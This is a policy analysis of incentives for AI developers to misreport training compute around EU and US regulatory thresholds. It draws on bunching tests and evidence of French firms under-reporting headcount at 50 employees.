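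Morningstar used the deleted figure to calculate that Anthropic's agreed payments of $1.25 billion a month for computing could cover SpaceX's spending in under a month. The calculation appears to leave out the chips. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 2 in April 2026 at $18.6 billion, which is about 15 months of Anthropic's payments. As with DeepSeek's $5.576 million, a figure that covers only some costs can make a company look far more efficient than it is.

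The SEC has punished false claims about AI, although its known cases do not seem to include one about training compute. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI in their services. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors, alleging that human workers completed purchases the company attributed to AI. A false figure for training compute would be harder to prove, because an investigator would need technical records and would have to show that the figure mattered to investors.

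AI companies now have more reason to expect questions about what they tell investors. David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters that his agency was examining these disclosures, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. But SEC enforcement continued to decline in the year to September 2026, with 348 actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). SEC leaders say they do not measure success by such totals.

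### When a boast reaches the European regulator

The AI Office can use a developer's public claims as evidence. If the example developer used 9.0×10^24 FLOP but advertised 1.2×10^25, officials could ask why it never sent a notification. The developer could admit that the advertisement was false, which would embarrass it and might concern its investors. Or it could repeat the false figure to the regulator, take on duties costing €5 million, and risk a fine for supplying incorrect information. The harm from either choice would probably outweigh the benefit of the exaggeration.

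The threshold discourages overstatement only when the inflated figure would cross it. A developer that used 6×10^24 FLOP could advertise 9×10^24 without appearing to have any obligations to the Commission. A large laboratory could advertise 5×10^26 instead of 3×10^26 without adding to its duties, although the Commission might notice that the advertised figure differed from the one in its filing.

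Developers who overstate compute in public have few reasons to do so in regulatory filings. A confidential figure brings no prestige, and an inflated one would weaken any attempt to rebut a systemic-risk classification. A company might still repeat an inflated public figure to avoid contradicting itself. A start-up slightly below 10^25 FLOP might also overstate its compute to get onto the public list of systemic-risk models, which it could see as official recognition that it competes with the leading developers, though it would then have to meet the duties that apply to those models. No such case is publicly known, but the filings are confidential.

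### Notifying early out of caution

Some developers will notify the Commission about models that never reach the threshold, usually out of caution rather than to boast. They may have to decide whether to notify before training begins, when they have only a forecast. If a developer expects to use 9.5×10^24 FLOP and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 15%, it has about a 36% chance of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It could wait, since crossing is less likely than not, but the Commission might later argue that it should have foreseen the crossing.

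Notifying early protects the developer against that argument. The notification is honest as long as the developer gives 9.5×10^24 as its estimate and explains the uncertainty. If the developer wrote 1.1×10^25 to make the notification look necessary, it would be over-reporting, even if it wasn't trying to impress anyone.

A developer can also report a high figure honestly under the counting rules. If it must count 9.7×10^24 FLOP, it could add 0.5×10^24 for training reward models, which the rules allow it to leave out, and report 1.0×10^25 after rounding. It might include the optional compute because its records don't separate it from the compulsory compute, or because it prefers to settle the question by notifying.

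How a developer publicizes its compute estimate may help the Commission judge whether the estimate is cautious or inflated. A developer that wants prestige will publish its highest estimate and leave it uncorrected if the run turns out smaller, while a cautious developer has little reason to advertise that estimate and will want to correct it. Punishing honest forecasts that prove too high would be a mistake, because developers would then wait to report until they were certain.

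Early notification can also be expensive. Suppose a developer has a 36% chance of crossing the threshold and starts the €2 million of pre-release compliance work from the earlier example when it notifies. There is a 64% chance that the law would not have required that work. A small company might therefore wait for better data from the training run before notifying.

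## How United States rules change the incentive

Developers have had less to gain from understating their training compute in the United States than in the EU, because American rules set a higher threshold and impose lighter duties above it. They have also had less need to put a false number in writing, because the state laws now in force or about to take effect do not require developers to report a compute figure, while the AI Act requires one from every developer above 10^25 FLOP.

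### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes its compute threshold as the first in use. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, presumably because a much smaller model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Companies that were training a covered model, or planned to, had to tell the federal government about the work, who owned the model's parameters, their security measures and the results of adversarial tests. The order did not require them to reduce any risk or delay a release.

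Companies also had to report large computing clusters. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the threshold as a single data centre with networking of 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP per second. About 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly as many as xAI announced for Colossus in 2024, would reach that peak and could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A developer that understated a model's compute would still have had to report a cluster of this size, and officials could have asked what it was for. A developer could have avoided the cluster report by splitting its chips between two sites, and Harned notes that methods for training across several sites were improving.

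In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and on large clusters, including any planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The proposal excluded speed gains from sparsity when calculating a cluster's peak speed. Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report.

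If the reports took 1,000 hours a year at $150 an hour, a low compute figure would have saved a developer $150,000 a year in paperwork, far less than the €5 million assumed earlier for the EU's systemic-risk duties. Keeping the information secret may have been worth more. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists the security risk of giving regulators sensitive information among the drawbacks of strict accounting rules. Suppose a developer saw a 1% chance each year of a leak that would cost it $100 million. Avoiding the reports would then have been worth another $1 million a year, or $5 million at a 5% chance. The saving was therefore clearly smaller than under the AI Act only for developers that trusted the government to protect their reports.

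Reporting a false figure to protect secrets would have been risky, though. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so the employee who signed the report would have faced more risk than the company.

The biological threshold affected much smaller organisations. A thousand H100 chips at 40% utilisation would reach 10^23 FLOP in about three days, at a rental cost of roughly $140,000, so a university laboratory could have crossed it. Paperwork costing $150,000 a year would have been a serious burden for the laboratory. But it might not have needed to under-report its compute, because the lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer that mixed in enough ordinary text could have argued that the 10^26 threshold applied instead.

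### Three state laws with one threshold

Three states have since passed laws on the most advanced models. The California Legislature passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

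All three laws call a company a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies under common control. The table's source for the RAISE Act is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its source for Illinois is a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it.

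| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Does later fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue condition for heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
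| Maximum penalty, including for banned false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| False information in a company's registration | No registration | $1,000 a day until corrected | $1,000 a day until corrected |

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its languages and intended uses, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and report regularly on risks from using their models internally. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

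None of these documents has to contain a compute figure. The registration statements in New York and Illinois cover names, addresses, owners and contacts, although New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, which could include compute. For now, a company decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP, and it files nothing if it concludes that it has not. Misreporting under these laws is therefore more likely to mean filing nothing than filing a false number.

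The bans on false statements don't clearly cover compute either. They apply to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. If a company falsely announced that its model was below 10^26 FLOP, a state attorney general would have to argue that this was a statement about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these bans.

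### Whether federal law will replace them

No federal law appears to have displaced the state laws as of early December 2026. President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In late November 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was still arguing that no president or agency can erase such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). There is also a federal scheme for frontier models, but it is voluntary, so a developer can stay out of it without misreporting its compute. The order behind the scheme left the compute level to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois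 Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Congress could override the states. A draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) led to a bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. Its state-law clause targets statutes like these three, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September. The bill's maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 100 days could cost a developer $100 million. That might deter a company near 10^26 FLOP that would risk staying silent under the state laws.

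### For whom the compute figure still matters

The heavier state duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so misreporting compute would change little for most developers. A laboratory with $10 billion in revenue and several models at 10^27 FLOP is a large frontier developer whatever compute it reports for its next model. At most, it could understate a smaller model's compute to avoid the separate report and risk summaries for that model. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could avoid only the lighter duties by under-reporting.

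The reported compute figure matters most to a company with high revenue and a single model near the threshold. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so this could be a bank, a carmaker or a software company. Suppose a software company with $2 billion in revenue used 1.05×10^26 FLOP to train its largest model. If it understated its compute by 6%, the model would appear to fall below the threshold and the company would escape all the heavier duties.

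Assume those duties cost the company $2 million a year. If it stays silent for a year, it fails to publish a framework, omits the risk summaries for one new model and misses four quarterly reports. If a court treated these as six separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $6 million in California and $16 million in New York. By the deterrence inequality, counting only fines, staying silent costs less than complying if the chance of punishment is below 33% in California or 12.5% in New York. One framework can serve both states, but each state can impose its own penalties, so the break-even chance for the two together is 9%. The EU could fine the same company up to $60 million, although the EU duties also cost more to meet.

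A developer that is already above 10^26 FLOP and has revenue near $500 million has more incentive to hold down its revenue than to under-report its compute. A company expecting $510 million could postpone a $15 million contract until January and avoid the heavier duties for another year. Falsifying revenue is less likely, because auditors check it and investors usually want it to be high. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help if the same owners controlled both halves.

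Harned notes that the AI Act would not cover a large parent model that its developer never offered in the EU. Under the three states' laws, training the parent would still make the company a frontier developer, even if nobody outside the company had used the model. But a student model distilled from that parent would not be subject to the duties that apply to each model if its own compute total was below 10^26 FLOP. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended definition does not.

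Companies that modify another developer's model can also stay below the threshold. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used enough compute to meet the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company that adds 4×10^25 FLOP to another developer's model of 1.5×10^26 therefore seems to fall outside both laws, although the finished model's total is 1.9×10^26. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated the modified version as a separate covered model because it set a threshold of 3×10^25 for fine-tuning.

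Some proposals would instead reward developers for reporting more compute. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost above $100 million. It would shield their developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they meet conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. A developer whose model used 9.5×10^25 operations would then have a reason to overstate its compute.

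Few companies are close enough to 10^26 FLOP for these incentives to matter yet. Crowell & Moring estimates that only a handful of models exceed the threshold, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the compute figure matter even less. It keeps 10^26 operations as the entry condition, but its heavier duties depend mainly on how much a company spends. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess how it manages catastrophic risk.

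The sponsors argue that tying the rules to large research investments spares small companies. A statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says this lets "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* attributes the argument to Scott Franklin, another sponsor.

Spending is also harder to misstate than training compute. It appears in accounts that auditors examine, and a company looking for investors often wants to show that it spends a lot. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70–100 million. A company that had spent $1 billion on AI could pay for at least ten such runs, so at least one of its models would probably have crossed the compute threshold. Taking 6% off that model's compute total would rarely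 change the company's duties.

But a company could slant its accounts instead. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, and companies often use the same chips to serve customers. A company with $1.2 billion in AI costs could assign 20% of them to serving customers and report $960 million in development spending. Because security and evaluation count, safety work could also push a company over the limit. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if they justify each exemption in an auditable report.

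The main objection to regulating by company size is that a small firm can have a dangerous model. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then require new laws. A start-up with $30 million in revenue could raise enough money for a training run above 10^26 FLOP and still have to give California little more than a short report and notice of serious incidents. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside all three state laws, although Biden's order would have covered it.

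Supporters can reply that the largest companies usually reach new capabilities first, which gives governments some warning before smaller ones catch up. That is a reasonable argument for starting with the largest companies, but a weaker one for ignoring a small company once it has caught up, especially since better algorithms keep reducing the compute it needs. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

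Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger duties, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, it can replace expensive human-written data, which takes no compute to produce, with cheap machine-generated data, which takes a lot. The state laws require both high compute and high revenue, so a company can escape the heavier duties by staying below either limit. An either-or test would cover a low-revenue start-up with a dangerous model, but the start-up's duties would then depend on its compute figure, which would give it a reason to understate that figure.

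California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer or model is covered, a criterion that favours definitions based on revenue and spending over those based on compute.

### One model with two lawful totals

A developer that operates in both the EU and the United States may have to count the same model's training compute in two ways. Suppose the software company trains another model with 8.6×10^25 FLOP for the main run, 0.9×10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 1.3×10^25 to generate private synthetic data. The European Commission counts all three, totaling 1.08×10^26. The state laws mention the original training run and later modifications, which total 9.5×10^25. An outside researcher might publish 8.6×10^25, because most estimates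 of training compute cover only the final pre-training run.

The company could therefore report 1.1×10^26 to the Commission and treat the model as below the state threshold without lying. Its position in the states is defensible but not certain. The laws list work that the total "shall include" without expressly excluding other work, so an attorney general could argue that generating the data was part of training.

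A much larger gap would be harder to defend. If the company reported 1.6×10^26 FLOP to the Commission, the 30% margin would allow a true EU total as low as 1.12×10^26, which is still above the state threshold of 10^26. Estimation error alone could not explain why the company considered itself below that threshold. The company would have to identify at least 1.2×10^25 FLOP of work that only the EU counts, or 6×10^25 if its estimate was accurate.

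The company's model is so far above 10^25 FLOP that the company has little reason to falsify its EU filing, and that filing limits what it can safely claim in the United States. But the limit works only if someone can compare the two claims, and the EU figure is confidential and the states don't collect one. For now, the constraint comes mostly from the company's own lawyers, who know that both claims could come up in an investigation or lawsuit.

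Casper and colleagues want developers to keep an itemised list of their compute, like the breakdown suggested earlier for the Commission. The software company could use the same list for every regulator, adding up the entries that each law counts. If the entries could not explain the difference between its two totals, the company would have made a mistake or left something out.

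## Evidence of misreporting around thresholds

As of early December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have found that an AI developer misreported its training compute. This is weak evidence that developers report honestly, because regulators have had few chances to catch a false figure. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months, and it could question a confidential filing without the public knowing. In the United States, the federal reporting duty was short-lived, and the state laws don't require developers to report a compute figure.

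Without cases of misreporting to study, researchers have to rely on statistics. They can look for a suspicious pattern in the compute figures near a threshold, or study an older law that also bases duties on a number companies report themselves.

### The bunching test

When duties begin at a certain number and people can influence that number, reported values tend to pile up just below it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, a researcher counts the cases in each narrow range of values, fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and extends the curve across it. The excess just below the threshold is

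E = observed number − predicted number

There should also be a gap just above the threshold, where the extra cases would otherwise have been.

Suppose the curve predicts four models between 9×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the data contain ten. The developers of the six extra models may have cut their training short, published their synthetic data so that it no longer counted, or reported false totals. The first two are legal, and all three have the same effect on E. The researcher needs a second record of how much compute each developer used to tell them apart.

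### Looking for bunching among AI models

Epoch AI's dataset of notable models is the obvious place to try the test. It has training compute estimates for about 450 models released between 2010 and 2024. The first step is to predict how many models would be just below 10^25 FLOP if nobody reacted to the threshold.

Kumar and Manning found that in each year from 2017 to 2023, developers used about ten times as much compute in total on models in one tenfold range of training compute as on models in the range below. Each model in the higher range also took about ten times as much compute, so the two ranges had about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year in the highest range. If the range around 10^25 has as many, roughly 1.7 models a year should fall between 7.7×10^24 and 10^25, where adding the Commission's 30% margin would bring a model to the threshold.

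With so few models, the count varies a lot by chance. If an average of 1.7 models a year fall in that range, four or more will do so in about one year in 11, and five or more in about one year in 34. A researcher might reasonably treat five as suspicious, but even if two developers slanted their figures into that range every year, the count would reach five in only about one year in four.

The test is even less useful at 10^26 FLOP. In April 2025 the dataset had only two models above that level, too few to fit a curve to. There are probably more now, but the American duties have changed too often for a stable pattern to form.

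Many of the figures in the dataset are also outsiders' estimates. If a developer reported 9.8×10^24 FLOP to the Commission and Epoch AI estimated 1.1×10^25 from public information, the dataset would not include the lower figure. Because Epoch AI leaves out synthetic data, a model could also appear below 10^25 in the dataset even though its developer had correctly notified the Commission.

Fast growth makes it harder to choose the smooth curve. At recent growth rates of four- to fivefold a year, a developer's models would pass from 7.7×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in about two months. The distribution of training compute also moves upwards every year, and Kumar and Manning found it unclear whether any standard distribution fits it. Researchers using different curves could therefore disagree about whether there is a small excess.

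The EU threshold is also too recent for the data to show an effect. Models enter the dataset some months after their release, which is why Kumar and Manning left out 2024 when they fitted their projections. The calculation above predicts 0.6 models just below the threshold in the four months since the Commission gained the power to fine developers, and some models released in that time are probably not in the dataset yet. Older data could still serve as a baseline, because no compute threshold was in force until late 2023 and any earlier cluster below 10^25 must have had another cause.

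### Few developers publish their compute

Testing for misreporting by looking for bunching near a threshold requires compute figures from developers, and most disclose none. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their most important model. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed the compute used for the final training run. The companies averaged 26% on the nine questions about computing resources, and Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero on them.

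The two companies that disclosed their compute were probably far below the EU threshold. A training run at 10^25 FLOP would cost tens of millions of euros, while IBM put the cost of its final pre-training run at $2 million and Writer spent about $6 million on compute. The published figures are therefore almost no evidence of how developers behave near the threshold.

Disclosure may also be getting worse. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6.00×10^23 FLOP for the 2024 index but gave no figure in 2025. The average score across all topics fell from 58 to about 41, although this partly reflects stricter questions and a different group of companies. Seven of the 13 companies prepared their own reports for the index. Wan and colleagues searched public documents for information on the other six, with help from an AI agent, and could have missed some.

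A company can also reveal a lot about its training compute without giving a total. DeepSeek received no credit for its compute figure, but it received credit for disclosing its hardware and the length of its training run, which outsiders can use to estimate the total. Nine of the 13 companies named their compute supplier.

When some developers don't publish their training compute, a bunching test can wrongly suggest misreporting or fail to detect it. Suppose six developers each train a model close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, three just below and three just above. If the three below publish their totals and the three above notify the Commission confidentially, the public data will show a cluster below the threshold and a gap above it, even though everyone told the truth. If one of the developers above the threshold instead falsely records 9.8×10^24 FLOP and publishes nothing, the public data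 will not change.

Secrecy is weak evidence of misreporting, because companies have many innocent reasons for it:

- Competitors could use the figure to work out how a model was made. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their investment in computing as an advantage worth protecting.
- Compute and model size together reveal roughly how much data a developer used, and companies facing copyright lawsuits have reason to say little about their data.
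- A contract with a supplier may forbid disclosure.
- Preparing the information takes time. One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy.
- Some companies see no demand for it. Another company told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other companies.

The pattern of secrecy also suggests that the threshold is not its main cause. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute, which are subject to the EU duties regardless of the exact amount.

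### French companies with 49 employees

The closest case with good data comes from French labour law, which imposes many duties on a company once it has 50 employees. The company must set up a health and safety committee and a works council, which represents the staff and has its own budget, and it must share profits with its workers. As with training compute, one more unit can bring a whole set of duties, and companies state their own size in their tax returns.

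Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used these returns in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* to estimate what the duties cost. Their data covered about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and their main results concern roughly 200,000 manufacturers. They measured each firm's size by averaging its employee counts at the end of each quarter of its financial year.

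Small firms are much more common than large ones, and the decline usually follows a simple rule called a power law:

number of firms with n employees ∝ n^(−β)

Garicano and colleagues estimated β at about 1.8. The French data followed this curve for small firms, but there were more firms than it implied from about 46 employees, with a sharp peak at 49, and fewer from 50 to about 58. From about 59 employees, the numbers followed a curve of the same shape, which the estimates imply was about 9% lower than the first. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size from one year to the next (12%) than firms with 47 (4%) or 52 (2%).

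Garicano and colleagues interpreted this mostly as avoidance. In their model, a firm that would otherwise have 53 employees stays at 49 if the duties would cost it more than the lost production. A much larger firm accepts the duties but hires fewer people than it otherwise would. From the distribution of firm sizes, they estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced GDP by 3.4%. If wages could fall freely to offset the cost, the loss would be 1.3%.

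Researchers studying French firms thought that lying about employee numbers was unlikely to matter much. Employers who lied to the authorities faced fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Workers are also hard to hide. Investment and working hours per employee rose just below the threshold, which suggests that firms were finding other ways to produce more without hiring.

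However, the rise in investment per employee could also result from firms under-reporting their headcount. A firm that invests €530,000 and has 53 employees invests €10,000 per employee. If it reports only 49 employees, the figure rises to about €10,800, even though its investment and actual workforce have not changed.

### What the payroll records showed

French employers also send the social security system a record of every employee, with start and end dates and hours worked. Mistakes in these records can lead to heavy fines, and certified payroll software produces them automatically. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) used these records to calculate the workforce size each firm should have reported in its tax return, under the same definition of size. In the recalculated figures, the peak at 49 disappeared, and there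 were about as many firms with 50 employees as a smooth curve would predict.

From 2002 to 2015, only 10–20% of firms reported exactly the recalculated number of employees. About half of the firms well below the threshold reported too few, mostly through small errors, even though they had nothing to gain. Near the 50-employee threshold, that share rose to about 70%. The extra 20 percentage points are the best sign of deliberate under-reporting, since carelessness should not become more common where under-reporting saves money.

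The size of the errors also suggests that firms under-reported to stay below 50 employees. The share of firms leaving out exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share leaving out two jumped at 51, and so on. Each of these omissions was just enough to bring the reported size down to 49. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), a longer paper, found the same pattern for firms that left out as many as 24 employees.

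That paper also tested whether the payroll calculation might be the faulty one. If firms really did cluster at 49 employees and random errors in the payroll data blurred that peak, some of those firms would appear to have 50 employees and about as many would appear to have 48. The firms that appeared to have 48 would then seem to have over-reported by one. But there was no jump in over-reporting at 48.

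These results suggest that under-reporting explains most of the peak, and perhaps all of it. The dispute is not completely settled, because Garicano and colleagues had also found a drop at 50 in payroll data, though a fainter one, and got similar cost estimates. Askenazy and colleagues have the better comparison because they rebuilt the exact number that firms are supposed to report on the tax form. They also found that firms reporting 49 employees went on to grow about as much as firms reporting 50 or more, which is hard to reconcile with many of them limiting their growth to stay below 50.

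### Why a false headcount was cheap and useful

French firms risked very little by lying about their headcount on tax returns. The headcount generally did not affect how much tax they owed, so tax inspectors had no reason to check it. Labour inspectors and social security officials used other definitions of size. The national statistics office considered the reported headcounts so unreliable that from 2008 it used payroll data instead where it could.

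Yet the false number was useful to employers because it was often the only one that unions and employees could see. The legal measure counted part-time staff according to their hours, and workers could not get the records needed to calculate it. The share of firms with a works council the following year jumped from about 25% to 60% when the reported size passed 49, but hardly changed when the true size, measured as the law required, passed 50. Payments under profit-sharing schemes followed the same pattern. In practice, the duties therefore depended on the number the employer chose to report.

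The fine and other losses in the deterrence inequality were close to zero, so a firm gained from lying however likely it was to be caught. The gain was modest. Askenazy and colleagues' figures imply that a works council cost a firm with 50 employees about €50,000 a year, including the time staff representatives spent on their duties. Some managers may have minded sharing control with their employees more than they minded the expense.

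Even so, not all firms lied. Some may not have known they could get away with it, and Askenazy and colleagues think others obeyed the law on principle. The researchers declined to estimate the cost of the duties from firms' behaviour, partly because a cost-benefit calculation leaves out such motives. An estimate of how many AI developers would misreport is open to the same objection if it is based only on fines and savings.

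A dispute over a borderline number can last for years. A French company said it had been too small to owe its workers a share of profits for 2005. An auditor for the company calculated that it had 49.98 employees in November 2004, while an auditor for the works council calculated 50.31. The workers went to court in 2009, and France's highest civil court decided in their favour in 2017.

### What the French case says about AI developers

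| | French firms at 50 employees | AI developers at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Who calculates the figure | The employer | The developer |
| What the figure measures | People on the payroll | An estimated number of operations |
| How many report | Thousands of firms near the threshold | Dozens of developers in all |
| Maximum fine for a false figure | Usually none | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

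If the Commission found an unusual number of models reported just below 10^25 FLOP, the rules might be discouraging developers from training larger models, or developers might be training them anyway and reporting less compute. The first would be an argument for raising the threshold, but the Commission could mistake the second for it. France may have made this mistake with its employee thresholds. According to Askenazy and colleagues, supporters of a 2019 law that softened those thresholds cited the work of Garicano and colleagues, whose estimates assumed that firms obeyed the rules.

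The French results also show that a low figure proves little by itself. About half of the firms under-reported even when they had no reason to, and counting employees is much easier than estimating compute. Even if half of all AI developers reported less than an outside estimate, that would be almost no evidence of dishonesty. A higher share just above the threshold than elsewhere would suggest deliberate under-reporting.

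Because of the fines, the French rate of under-reporting is a poor forecast for AI. A developer that invents a figure risks millions of euros, so outright lies are probably rarer than they were among French employers. Slanted estimates, which are harder to punish, are a closer match to the French under-reporting. If French employers had been allowed the Commission's 30% margin, a firm with 63 employees could have reported 49.

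French under-reporting was also largely temporary. Ten years later, the firms that had under-reported were almost as likely to report 50 or more employees as similar firms that had not, so they had mostly delayed their duties while they grew. An AI developer might likewise under-report the compute of its first model above the threshold and report the next one correctly, because it has hired a safety team by then or the next model is too large to hide. But delay matters more for AI, since the first model may be out of date before its developer starts to comply.

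Errors in outside estimates would make any bunching harder to see among AI models. Garicano and colleagues estimated that random errors in the French headcounts were typically about 12%. They also calculated that if the errors were much larger, with a typical estimate wrong by a factor of about 1.6, the effect of the threshold would be almost invisible. The two methods of estimating training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so outside estimates could easily hide a cluster of AI models.

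Comparing two records for each model would avoid part of this problem but would still require many models. Suppose, as in France, that 50% of developers normally reported less than the independent record and 70% did so just above the threshold. With 20 models in each group, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 90 models in each group, each with a reported figure and an independent record. Even if 165 models are above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as projected, most will not be close to the threshold. A regulator will therefore learn more from examining individual models than from looking for a pattern among them.

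## How a false figure could be discovered today

To check an individual model, the AI Office needs the developer's records or someone who has seen them. The AI Act does not require cloud providers to report their customers' training runs, so the Office depends on information that it requests from developers or that other people volunteer. Both sources affect p, the chance that the Commission detects a false figure and punishes the developer.

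### Asking the developer for records

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to demand the technical documentation that developers must keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That information could include raw training logs, and the Commission could also request it from open-weight developers, who may be exempt from keeping the documentation. A developer remains responsible for any false statement a lawyer makes on its behalf.

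A detailed request is hard to answer falsely. Suppose the example developer trained on 18 trillion tokens and reported 15 trillion. Training proceeds in steps, each using a batch of data. At 15 million tokens per step, the real run took 1.2 million steps, but the reported one would have taken 1 million. Training software usually records the step number in its logs and in saved copies of the model. The developer would have to alter all of these, along with its records of chip use and any messages where engineers mentioned the run's length. If the AI Office asked only for the total, the developer would only have to repeat one false number.

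Logs are less useful for detecting a slanted estimate. If the developer left out its private synthetic data and reported everything else correctly, the logs of the main run would match its figure. The AI Office would have to ask specifically how much compute the developer used to generate data.

Article 91 also covers only the developer of the model. The Commission cannot use it to question the developer's cloud provider.

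### The requests of August 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office first used this power on 24 August 2026, in letters titled "Simple request for information". The date fits what Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

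Accounts of who received the letters differ. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who put the total at more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gave the same number for the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but did not name them. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the letters went mainly to companies without such contact, and notes that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

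Virkkunen said the security questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of released models. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. The spokesman also mentioned questions about how companies train their models.

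No public account of the AI Office's questions mentions training compute. The Office may still have asked for it, since developers must include it in their technical documentation. But the additional questions for systemic-risk models presumably went to developers whose models the Office already considered systemic-risk, so a developer that should have notified the Office about its model but didn't would probably have received only the general questions.

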